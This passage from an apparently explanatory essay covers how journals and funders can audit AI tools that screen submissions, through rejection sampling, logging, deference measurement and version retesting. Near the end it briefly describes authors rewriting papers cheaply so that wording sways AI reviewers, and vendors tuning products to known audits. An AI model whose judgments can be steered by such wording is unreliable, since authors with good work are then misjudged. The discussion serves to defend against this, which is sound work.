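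If a screener's score decides which papers go forward, the auditor should check how it weighs errors as well as whether it finds them, by comparing the scores of the clean and altered copies. A fatal flaw should lower the score a good deal and a typo hardly at all. A screener that lists both but deducts the same amount for each is useful for proofreading, but its scores are a poor basis for choosing papers.

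### Full review of a random sample of rejections

A journal can run all of these tests before launch. They can't show how many good papers the screener will stop, because that depends on what authors submit. To find out, the journal has to send a random sample of the stopped papers to full review.

In the earlier example, the journal's screener stopped 400 of 1,000 submissions and sent the other 600 to full review, which accepted 90. The editors draw 80 of the 400 at random and have them fully reviewed, and 2 are good enough to accept. The best estimate is therefore that the screener stopped 10 good papers (400 × 2/80). Adding the 90 accepted papers gives 100 good papers in total, so the false rejection rate would be 10%.

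With only two acceptances, the estimate depends heavily on chance. The 95% range for 2 out of 80 is 0.3% to 8.7%, or about 1 to 35 of the 400 papers, though the true minimum is 2 because the editors have already found two. At the upper end, the journal is losing 35 of 125 good papers, a false rejection rate of 28%, so the screener could be excellent or terrible.

Suppose the editors want 95% confidence that the screener loses no more than 10% of their good papers, which here means that no more than 2.5% of its rejections are wrong. The sample they need depends on how many acceptable papers turn up in it:

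| Acceptable papers found | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 119 |
| 1 | 188 |
| 2 | 250 |

The editors should fix the sample size in advance, because adding papers until the result looks good would make the confidence level meaningless. A sample of 188 is reasonable. It would give a screener that wrongly stops only 2 papers in 400 about a three in four chance of passing. To show a loss of no more than 5%, the journal would need about 250 papers even if none turned out to be acceptable.

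At three reviews per paper, a sample of 188 papers takes 564 reviews, nearly half of the 1,200 that the screener saves. The journal could spread the sample over several years, or pool it with other journals that use the same tool, but only if the model, prompt and pass mark stay the same.

The editors could also sample more heavily where mistakes are likely. Of the 400 stopped papers, they might review half of the 100 that came closest to passing and a tenth of the other 300, which again makes 80. Each acceptable paper found in the first group then counts as 2, and each one found in the second counts as 10. If they find one in each group, the estimate is 12 lost papers. They shouldn't skip the lowest-scoring papers, because a screener would give low scores to good work that it misinterpreted.

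The reviewers should not know that the screener stopped these papers, so the editors need to mix them in with ordinary submissions. Some will be accepted by luck. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one accepted 14.9% of those the other rejected. Sending each sampled paper to two separate sets of reviewers would help the editors tell a lucky paper from one that the screener clearly misjudged.

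### Checks after launch

The handbook *Funding by algorithm*, from the Research on Research Institute, is written for funders, but most of its advice on running an AI system would suit journals too. It recommends that staff regularly assess a subset of cases without AI and compare the results. It also recommends letting users report errors as they find them, recording every change to the model and its data, and reporting regularly to the people affected. It also warns about systems that drift into new uses, such as a model developed for biomedical proposals that a funder later applies to social science.

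These audits require good logs. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want funders to record every flag, including those that people overrule. For each submission, the log should hold the file, the exact model version and prompt, the output, the pass mark, and the person's decision and reason. AAAI saved the output of every stage of its system. To protect confidentiality, its agreement with OpenAI barred the company from keeping any inputs or outputs, so an auditor would have to rely on the conference's own records.

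The log records how often people overrule the screener, but that number is hard to interpret on its own. If editors never overrule it, the screener may always be right, or the editors may have stopped checking. The experts at the "la Caixa" Foundation overruled 26% of flags in the 2022 trial and 36% in 2023, which could mean that the models got worse or that the experts became more willing to overrule them.

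A journal can measure how much editors defer to the screener by hiding its verdict from them in a small random share of cases. If editors reject 70% of flagged papers when they see the flag and 50% when they don't, seeing the flag raises the rejection rate by 20 percentage points. A funder could also mix a few old proposals that were funded into the flagged ones and count how often the checkers overrule the flag. The checkers should know that this sometimes happens, but not which proposals are involved.

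Appeals correct individual mistakes if the author learns why the paper was rejected and somebody new looks at it. They are a poor measure of the error rate because confident and well-connected authors are probably more likely to appeal, and others may submit elsewhere. According to *Funding by algorithm*, applicants to the "la Caixa" Foundation can opt out of the AI screening. This protects those who distrust it but doesn't help applicants who learn of a mistake only after the rejection.

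The journal should repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the pass mark changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) offers a good template. Twenty models, including successive versions from the same companies, reviewed papers using the ICLR 2027 review form. The paper compares how many papers each version would accept and counts how many cross the threshold in each direction.

A journal comparing two versions of a screener should check both the acceptance rate and the number of papers whose decision changes. Suppose an old and a new version each accept 150 of the same 500 papers, but 40 papers pass only under the old version and 40 others only under the new one. The acceptance rate is the same, yet 80 papers would get a different decision. Some decisions would change between runs even without an update, so the journal should also run the old version twice and use the number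 of changed decisions as a baseline.

Retesting is cheap once the editors have rated a set of papers. The 23,652 reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost about 5.8 cents each, so scoring 500 papers five times would cost about $145. The main expense is replacing the test papers, because newer models may have been trained on the published ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* excludes a paper from a model's results if the model recalls it.

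### What organisers and funders have published

The most complete audit from a funder is Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' account of the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial. Staff of the foundation and its contractors wrote it, but they were open about the system's failures, including one funded project that it would have screened out. The audit did not include paired tests.

*Funding by algorithm* gives a more favourable account of the same trial. It calls one funded project among 86 stopped proposals a high level of accuracy, but 1 in 86 is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false rejection rate. The handbook also says the live system "self-evaluates" by counting each proposal that the models and two experts stop as a "win", so a good proposal that they all misjudged would count as a success.

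Conferences have published more than journals. Examples include SPECS and ICML's randomised experiment on reviewing policies, for which Kim and colleagues also surveyed the reviewers. Of those allowed limited help from a model, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that the rules prohibited. Publishing that figure would be uncomfortable for most organisers, but others need it to plan their own rules. EMNLP's 2026 trial shows authors the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in decisions. The trial can therefore collect evidence without risk to anyone's paper.

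No journal publisher appears to have released a comparable audit of a triage tool. A useful one would fit on two pages and report the standard, the items, how closely the editors agreed with each other and with the screener, the results of the paired and seeded tests, and the estimated number of good papers lost, with its range.

### Is human judgment a fair standard?

If editors share the faults that King and Worthington find in human review, a screener that agrees with the editors has learned those faults too.

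An audit should not rely only on the screener's agreement with editors. Paired tests and seeded errors don't depend on the editors' taste, because the auditor knows in advance that the author's university should make no difference and that a reversed citation is wrong. The journal can also give the paired versions to its editors, showing each editor only one version of a paper. If the editors favour famous universities more than the screener does, its disagreement with them on that point counts in its favour.

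An audit would still miss some faults. If the editors, the reviewers and the screener all undervalue an unfamiliar method, the ratings will agree and full review of the random sample will confirm the rejections. Editors from outside the journal's usual circle might notice the problem, and a search some years later for rejected papers that became influential elsewhere might reveal it. Baumann and colleagues are right that nobody has a true measure of a paper's quality. But authors are entitled at least to a screener that does what the journal says it does, and an audit can show whether they have one.

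### Can people game a published audit?

Authors can learn from published audit results what the screener gets wrong. If the results show that cautious wording lowers a score by half a point, authors will stop writing cautiously. AAAI kept its prompts secret for a similar reason, although Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish their prompts.

Secrecy probably protects less than it seems to. Authors can practise on any popular model, and Baumann and colleagues' automated rewrites cost about 25 cents per paper. A sensible compromise is for the journal to publish the methods, error rates and model version, and to show the prompt and test papers to an outside auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. If the audit finds that wording sways the score, the journal should fix the fault or stop using the score before publishing the details.

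Vendors also have an incentive to game the audit by tuning their product to a well-known test. A journal can guard against this by planting errors in its own recent submissions, with the authors' permission, and changing the errors each year. The random sample of rejections is the hardest part to game because neither authors nor vendors can know which papers the editors will draw. A vendor can reliably improve the result only by stopping fewer good papers.
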